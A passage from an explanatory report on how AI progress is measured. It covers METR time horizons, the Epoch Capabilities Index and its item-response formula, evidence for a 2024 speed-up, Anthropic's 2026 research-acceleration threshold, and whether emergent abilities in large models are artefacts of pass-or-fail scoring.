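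Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities *α*ⱼ directly. With a suitable choice of zero and unit, the abilities match METR's published chart almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore show ability at METR's tasks well, even where it is a poor guide to how long a task a system can do.

The human times are another source of error. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting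 for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves every horizon by the same number of doublings. A factor that grows with task length would change it. Suppose METR timed its longer tasks with more skilled people, and that people of constant skill would take times proportional to *t*^1.2, where *t* is the measured time. Each measured doubling would then be 1.2 true doublings, and a measured doubling time of six months would really be five months. ErnestScribbler says this bias could change the doubling time, but needs more data from METR to test it.

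### Whether capability has a unit

Lewis argues that AI capability has no interval scale at all, so better human timings would not resolve the objection. A measurement has to support two inferences, from the score to what the test measures, and from that to what people care about. Claims about order need only a positive correlation at each step, while claims about size need a relationship close to a law. Running times meet the stricter requirement, so we can say that a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 meters is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. The same times can't show how much better one footballer is than another, because running speed is only loosely related to footballing ability, which has no unit.

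Lewis suggests that the exponential shape of METR's chart reflects how people work as much as how AI improves. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with the task's difficulty relative to that person's ability. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code, so the length of a "two-hour task" depends on who does it. Lewis also finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of raw score on METR's suite. The same results look like roughly steady progress when plotted as raw scores, with a steeper slope since 2024.

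Nguyen and Fithian note that the fitting doesn't use release dates, so the growth over time in the METR plot is an empirical finding. The choice of scale can turn equal gains in score into equal numbers of doublings, but it can't make the gains occur at regular intervals. *How to game the METR plot* objects that steady doublings follow almost tautologically from assuming a logistic curve, which seems too strong.

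Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale has equal units in one sense. Each extra unit multiplies a system's odds of success by the same factor on every task, much as 100 extra points in the Elo rating system improve a chess player's odds equally against every opponent. In chess, that is nearly all people want to know, because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning. For AI, Lewis calls such a scale "the right ruler for the wrong thing". It measures how readily a system completes the tasks on the test, but the curve relating that to software engineering in general could still have almost any shape, as long as it rises.

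Lizka Vaintrob, whom Lewis cites, made an earlier version of the argument about benchmarks that combine varied tasks and report the fraction solved. Whoever picks the tasks decides how much of the scale each range of ability covers. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 difficult mathematics problems, so a 20-point jump means 60 more solved problems. Those 60 might reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or they might be similar problems that one missing skill had blocked, and you have to look at the problems to find out. It can even be unclear which of two models is better if one solves more of the ordinary problems and the other solves more of the hardest.

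### Replies

Vaintrob is less concerned about measures with natural units, such as time horizons, the profits of AI agents, or how much faster people work with AI help. Lewis agrees that minutes are a natural unit, but of task length, not capability. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad, because what people will pay for an upgrade at least reflects how much it is worth to them. Value and measured ability can diverge widely. For example, Lewis says coding agents have changed the way many programmers work, while the time horizon curve stayed on trend.

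Extrapolation can mislead even when the unit is natural. One commenter on Lewis's essay liked revenue as a measure, but noted that if the trend continued, in about three years Anthropic would be earning as much as the rest of the world economy.

The broad picture arguably survives any reasonable choice of scale. Models improve on nearly every test, and no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can turn a rise into a fall. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons from 50 to more than 200 minutes in software and reasoning domains, but all were doubling every two to six months. Lewis accepts that intuition can rule out some scales, and that people can often put large gaps in order. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland, although nobody has a unit of democracy.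 But Lewis denies that this is enough to say whether AI is accelerating or how large a particular step was.

Other commenters doubted that the problem is unique to AI. One pointed out that even with temperature, cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. This commenter thought engineers manage by asking narrower questions and checking whether their measurements predict the outcomes they need. Lewis similarly advises arguing about specific abilities and risks in their own units. Another commenter said that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. A third thought that time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, measure the same thing in different units. Lewis says much the same at the start of the essay, but this agreement doesn't settle whether the steep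 curve or the straight line is the right picture of progress.

Forecasters don't need an interval scale of capability. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's suite would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Whether that prediction is right doesn't depend on the scale used to plot the results. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra already considered the prediction much too conservative. A claim that a model is ahead of trend can also be meaningful without an interval scale if the forecaster specifies the shape of the trend in advance.

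Past results alone don't determine that shape. METR found that an exponential curve fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss found that four plausible curves fit the newer data about equally well, though their forecasts differ greatly. Data on longer horizons would help to tell the curves apart, but METR's current tasks can't measure those horizons reliably.

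## Whether a combined index can show that progress sped up

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better, while o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. To find out whether progress sped up over several years, researchers therefore have to combine benchmarks into one index. An abrupt change in slope remains abrupt under any smooth change of scale, so one in the combined index would be good evidence of a real speed-up, unless combining the benchmarks created it.

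### How the index works

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from psychological testing. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Two people who answered different questions can then be compared, as long as enough other people's answers link the two sets. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this to AI by treating each model as a person and each whole benchmark as one question. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses their formula:

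$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

*C*ₘ is the capability of model *m*, and *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope *α*_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. It is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, and shallow when the tasks range from trivial to very hard. The function *σ* is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts any gap between capability and difficulty into a score between 0% and 100%.

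Solving for the gap shows how a score *s* becomes a capability:

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b} \ln\frac{s}{1 - s}$$

On a benchmark with slope 1, a model that scores 27% is about one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, since ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1. A model that scores 88% is about two units above it, since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. The two models are about three units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them about one and a half units apart.

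The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, but this is no more of a problem than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI has since stretched and shifted the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. It estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the available scores, without using release dates or computing power. The roughly straight line that appears when Ho and colleagues plot capability against time is therefore a finding, if one accepts the scale.

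### What the data can settle

The formula assumes the shape of the curve, which determines how much each gain counts. On the logistic curve, a gain from 27% to 50% counts about as much as one from 88% to 95%, and a gain from 97% to 98% counts about ten times as much as one from 50% to 51%. A few mislabeled questions can therefore greatly change a model's estimated capability if most of its scores are near the ceiling.

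The data provide a good deal of evidence about the order of the models, and they would count against a curve that fitted badly in the middle of the range. But they can't show which curve is right when the candidates differ mainly at the ends. Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, points to a test in which a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did (it explained 86.8% of the variation, against 86.4%).

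The choice of intervals hardly affects the broad picture. Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which discards the intervals, and the ranks still had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values. The choice matters more when comparing particular steps, such as whether the gain from one version of Gemini to the next was larger than the gain from o3 to o3-pro.

A more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, though it may be shifted or stretched. Suppose AI is slowing down, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Scores on new tests would keep rising quickly, and progress could look steady. The formula can distinguish this from real steady progress, because narrower tests get steeper slopes, but only if the curves share a shape. If each benchmark's curve can have a different shape, the scores determine only the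 order of the models.

The index also reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", captures much of what the single number misses. This dimension combines strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics. Any one-number index has to weigh such abilities against each other, and the weights depend on which benchmarks it includes.

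### The bend in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the best models' capabilities over time and estimating from the data where the lines met. They met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast.

They had also tested the method on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but when the rate had not changed, it still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average and up to 54% of the time in the worst conditions. They had set a factor of two as the threshold for a detection, and 1.95 falls just short of it. On its own, the result is a reason to investigate further.

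METR's time horizons began doubling faster in the same year. Their doubling time fell from about seven months to about four, which makes progress 1.75 times as fast if every doubling counts equally. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses METR's revised task suite of January 2026, estimates that the horizons grew roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about twice as fast as threefold growth on a logarithmic scale.

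In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the idea more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well each curve predicted the later part. On three of four measures (ECI, time horizons and an index built from mathematics tests), a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. The best fit overall used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, which is both a jump in level and a change of slope.

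The result held when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases, so a busier release schedule doesn't explain it. The fourth measure, an index made from WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML tests models on writing machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools.

### A rival explanation

Lewis thinks the apparent acceleration may come from changes in the benchmarks. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, just as reasoning models arrived, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. An index that adds many tests of what new models are good at will favour those models.

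A combined index can rise faster because its mix of tests has changed, even if models are not improving any faster. Suppose models gain one unit of general knowledge and three units of reasoning every year. An index made of tests that are four-fifths knowledge and one-fifth reasoning rises by 1.4 units a year. If new tests reverse those proportions, the index rises by 2.6 units a year, almost twice as fast.

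Lewis found some evidence in the slopes that the instrument is changing. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI uses to prevent extreme slopes. Steeper slopes don't distort the measured gain if the fit estimates them correctly, because the formula divides by them, but an error in the slope causes an error in the gain. If a benchmark's true slope is 2 and the fit estimates 1.5, a real gain of three units is recorded as four.

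METR's suite also combines different sets of tasks. According to Lewis, the shortest quarter or so of the tasks are mostly single steps of software work from a set called SWAA, while most of the rest are longer projects from a set called HCAST. Progress on the suite speeds up at about the point where models have finished a quarter of the tasks, which is where the tasks change from mostly SWAA to mostly HCAST.

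The longer tasks should separate models more sharply because they require more steps to go right. If a model has a chance *p* of getting each step right, it completes a project of a hundred steps with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. When *p* rises from 99% to 99.5%, the chance of completing the project rises from about 37% to 61%. A steady improvement in *p* would therefore look faster on the long tasks than on the short ones.

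This would also explain the odd fact that counting every short task that Opus 4.6 failed as a pass lowers its 50% time horizon by about a quarter. The single fitted curve is a compromise between a gentle decline in success rate over the short tasks and a steep one over the long tasks. Without the short failures, it follows the steep decline more closely and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

If Lewis is right, ECI and time horizons don't corroborate each other, because both began to use reasoning tests to evaluate reasoning models, and both trends steepened where those tests came to dominate.

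Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. The same slopes could mean that benchmarks became sharper and that the formula corrected for it exactly as it should. Old benchmarks might also have shallow slopes simply because most of the models tested are recent and bunch near the top of them. The cut at the start of 2024 is arbitrary, Lewis had to look up some of the release dates, and nobody has refitted the index on the older or newer benchmarks alone. (Lewis expects that doing so would mostly add noise.)

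Epoch AI's other two measures don't settle the question either. WeirdML shows no bend, as Lewis's account predicts for a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope and no join. But Epoch AI attributes this to companies not having trained their models for such constrained conditions. It also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a bend. The mathematics index did bend, but only one of its component tests dates from before 2024, and that test has a slope 30–40% lower than the rest.

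The timing doesn't fit either explanation perfectly. Ho and colleagues put the bend several months before reasoning models appeared, although the date can't be very precise with so few record-setting models. The better fit with two lines supports some real difference between the kinds of model. If harder tests exaggerated all models' progress, models without long reasoning should also have sped up once they reached those tests. But tests tilted towards reasoning would also give reasoning models the advantage Epoch AI observed.

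Models probably improved faster at mathematics and programming from 2024, since companies had begun training them heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. It is also unclear whether models improved faster at other work, and Epoch AI itself warns that they may not have.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

A newer claim compares recent progress with the faster pace that followed the bend. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether AI is now speeding up its own development at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic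 was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. METR estimates that it has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. When METR varied the choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

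The factor falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later climb look steeper than it was. If so, 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. In that case their scores are misleading, and 1.9 may be about right.

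Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That explanation no longer works once the newer internal models are added. Someone who saw only the public releases could therefore reasonably have concluded that capability jumped once, while the fuller record suggests that the rate of progress changed.

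AECI shares ECI's weaknesses, and some of them are worse. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several that Anthropic acknowledged. Most of the available benchmarks were too easy for the model, a different reasonable selection would have made it look better or worse, and few tests and models linked Anthropic's internal results to the public data. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Lewis's explanation of 2024 doesn't directly apply, because METR's baseline begins in March of that year, so almost all of it comes after the bend. But a similar problem could arise if the hard tests added since October 2025 happen to suit Anthropic's newest models.

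METR had other evidence, but Anthropic removed a majority of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR says that it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgment may therefore rest on better evidence than AECI, but outsiders can't check it.

The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Anthropic had earlier attributed the upward bend at Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers.

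### Other measures from the same autumn

Two weeks later METR published a broader update, in which Kinniment and colleagues tested public models from several companies, lengthened the task suite and introduced a combined index, the MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the result as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so horizons could keep doubling at the quick pace they reached after 2024 without speeding up further.

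The update also included work that is hard to check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A doubled rate of progress on well-specified tasks may therefore be weak evidence of progress in this kind of judgment, which AI research also needs.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment rather than to research done by AI.

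| Measure | Models | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Best public models, before and after April 2024 | 1.95 times as fast |
| METR time horizons, in doublings | Best public models, before and after the 2024 change | 1.75 times as fast |
| AECI | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones, since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| AECI with other companies added | All developers, since October 2025 | 1.4 times as fast |
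| Google DeepMind's index | Google's own | No significant change |

These results could all be correct. Anthropic may have sped up while Google did not, and a company catching up can improve faster than the frontier. But the companies built their indexes separately and publish too little about them for anyone to convert one into another. Some of the disagreement could come from the choice of benchmarks.

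### A threshold at twice the rate

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that depends on the size of the speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

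The word "fastest" matters a lot because progress on ECI had already sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024. Measured against the slower rate before April 2024, progress would have almost reached the threshold long before the events METR describes, and today's pace might be nearly four times the baseline. If the 2024 bend is partly an artefact, nobody knows what the fastest earlier rate was.

Small differences near the threshold have already caused a dispute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its public August risk report, said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of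 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

It's doubtful whether a factor of two means anything on a scale that may give only order. A sudden doubling of the slope does survive a smooth change of scale, but only at the moment when it happens. METR compared averages over many months, during which the index covered a good deal of ground. Suppose an index rises by one point a month for 20 months and then by two points a month for a year:

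| What each further point is worth | Average pace afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|
| The same as the last one | 2.0 times |
| 2.5% less than the last one | 1.2 times |
| 2.5% more than the last one | 3.5 times |

Nobody can show that AECI points differ in value by less than 2.5%. Lewis would say the question has no answer, because the equal spacing of the points comes from the logistic curve, not from anything observed about capability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the size of a gain also depends on what people want from a model. They imagine two engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer errors, so the benefit runs out as the success rate nears 100%. The other wants agents to do ever longer tasks and can keep benefiting indefinitely. The same new model could therefore be a small improvement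 for one engineer and a large one for the other.

The most promising reply is to use a better unit. Cotra treats overall capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. "Twice the rate" then means twice as many doublings of effective compute a year, and a doubling of compute is the same thing at every level. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so the index might serve as a stand-in. But their conversion between the two was very uncertain. They estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, but the estimate ranged from no cut to a fiftyfold one depending on the model family used. Lewis replies that even an exact figure for effective compute would measure efficiency rather than capability, since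 a tenfold gain need not make a model ten times as capable.

Cotra's argument shows how much the estimated speed-up in researchers' labor can depend on the factor used. If better methods alone have doubled the pace of overall progress, those methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before, because computing power supplies part of the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra squares that figure to estimate the speed-up in their labor, which gives four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. With METR's all-developer factor of 1.4 instead of two, the first two steps would give a speed-up in labor of only about three times.

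A company could also defend the threshold as a tripwire that doesn't need a true unit of capability. A threshold for the rate of progress on AECI is meaningful if everyone knows in advance which benchmarks and models count, which months form the baseline and how to fit the line. This seems to be the best argument for such a rule, but the policy, as Cotra describes it, doesn't specify all of those details. As things stand, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the range from 1.1 to 2.9 that METR found by varying its own analysis.

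## Pass-or-fail scoring and sudden abilities in larger models

Besides the speed-ups over time discussed so far, a jump can appear between models of different sizes, if the small ones all fail a task and a larger one succeeds. The best-known claim of such a jump dates from 2022, and much of the dispute over it is about the scoring rule.

### The 2022 claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper adds that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against size, performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical size, then rises well above chance. The paper mainly measures size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Most of its evidence comes from results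 other groups had already published on models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM.

One of the tasks is to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored close to zero. The 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, scored higher. LaMDA models scored close to zero unless their training used at least about 10²³ operations.

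Another task, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-3 and a later model, Chinchilla, did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes, which took up to about 5 × 10²³ operations to train. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of network. But PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later did better than guessing without that change.

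Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of tests, by how scores changed with model size. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task showed sudden jumps in score. They also did not think an ability always appears at the same model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

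Some of the graphs have wide gaps between models. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, DeepMind's Gopher model with 7 billion parameters scored at chance, and the next larger one, with 280 billion, scored well above it. The larger model used more than 40 times as much training compute. For Chinchilla, the corresponding difference in compute was more than 60-fold. The scores could have risen gradually across those gaps without anyone seeing it.

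### How exact matching bends the curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. They start from the loss, which is −ln *p* when a model gives probability *p* to the correct next token. Average loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. If it follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, then

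$$-\ln p = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative, so *p* rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer is *L* tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^L$$

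A rule that counts wrong tokens instead gives an expected *L*(1 − *p*) errors, which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For a ten-token answer:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.02 percentage points to the exact-match score when *p* is 0.5 and about 6 when *p* is 0.95. The curve becomes steep, but it has no discontinuity. Taking the tenth root of the exact-match score recovers *p*, so in this simple model the two scores express the same quantity on different scales.

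How sudden the rise looks also depends on which model sizes researchers test. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5 and the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size. The exact-match score then rises from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. Someone who tested only the smallest model and one a thousand times larger would see a jump from 0.1% to 42%.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. When a model adds numbers, for example, one mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, the exact-match rate is higher than *p*ᴸ. In the extreme case, where the tokens are either all right or all wrong, the exact-match rate is just *p*, and the scoring rule adds no steepness.

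The formula also doesn't explain jumps on tests like Word in Context, where the model only chooses an option. A question's score on these tests switches from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a gradually changing hidden score crosses a threshold. But a test averages many questions, so its score jumps sharply only if many of them switch at about the same model size. If they switch at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

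### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first rescored GPT-3's arithmetic. They tested four models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for exact answers, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump at the largest sizes. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. Performance now improved smoothly with size. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*ᴸ predicts.

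For models they could not run themselves, they surveyed the published BIG-Bench results. They used a score that compares the total rise across model sizes with the typical step between neighbouring sizes, so a high value means that most of the rise came at once. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of a separate list of jumps that Wei had identified by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability.

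The 92% figure would be less striking if most tasks used those two metrics anyway. A more direct check used LaMDA, whose outputs are public. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grading and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with networks that classify handwritten digits or letters when they gave a network credit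 only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

The image experiments show that a scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but not that this happened in any particular language task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the earlier reports may be a mirage.

They also warn that anyone who searches every combination of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench should expect to find a few impressive jumps by chance. The benchmark has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, although they put the number near a million.

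### How a small test turns a low score into zero

A test with *n* questions can't record a score between zero and 1/*n*. If a model's true success rate is *q* and its attempts are independent, it gets every question wrong with probability

$$P(\text{score of zero}) = (1-q)^n$$

The model in the table with *p* = 0.5 has a success rate of about 0.1%. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times in ten. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Some early tests were much smaller. One of the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined most closely had only 32 questions.

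When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic problems, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance, even under exact matching. The smaller models had some ability, but they succeeded too rarely for the original test to detect it.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for rare successes by repeating the same question instead of writing new ones. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until a fixed number *r* pass. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They usually stopped after one or two successes, or after 100,000 attempts if none came. They measured success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models and found that these rates rose steadily with model size.

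Repeated sampling doesn't help much with multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options answers correctly a quarter of the time, and the noise from guessing can hide small gains in knowledge. Hu and colleagues therefore limited the method to tasks on which random guessing almost never succeeds.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against emergent abilities can be set out in four steps:

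1. A model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size.
2. Pass-or-fail scoring and small tests can make smooth improvement look like a jump.
3. The reported jumps disappear under a smoother score or on a larger test.
4. Therefore the reported abilities did not arrive suddenly or unpredictably.

Wei and colleagues' own data mostly support the idea that the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved with size even among small models that scored close to chance. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve bent at about the size where the score began to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss at first fell for right and wrong options alike. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, which does not require knowing the answer. The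 losses for right and wrong options separated only at larger sizes, and accuracy then rose substantially.

Scoring can create a jump. Wei and colleagues said in 2022 that exact matching might disguise gradual gains, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because performance on three writing tasks still jumped under several scores that give partial credit. However, partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in simulations that a version of ROUGE, a partial-credit score that compares the word sequences in two texts, also changes sharply when the error rate changes a little.

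The third premise, that the jumps disappear under smoother scores, holds for the GPT-3 arithmetic tasks but not in every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested saved copies from different stages of training on twelve datasets and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

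On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually climbed. Those four were MMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability of the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, on which lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement is misleading. A model that gives option A a probability of 100% on every question has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that gives each of the four options 25% on every question scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. Before the threshold, the real models did no better than 0.75.

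A smooth improvement in the Brier score may happen entirely within the range of guessing, which weakens the LaMDA test in the 2023 reply. Du and colleagues think that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown there, but their reading depends on an assumption about how the earlier researchers adjusted the scores for the number of options. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that researchers have to compare a score with a baseline for the task, not just check whether the score is continuous.

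Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, not a sudden leap to high scores. An abrupt bend remains after any smooth change of scale, so the choice of units can't explain it. But the threshold is in training loss rather than model size, and a smaller model can also cross it with enough training. Its value, 2.2, means little outside their experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides that text into tokens. They also scored the word problems only by exact match, so a milder version of the *p*ᴸ effect could still be influencing those results.

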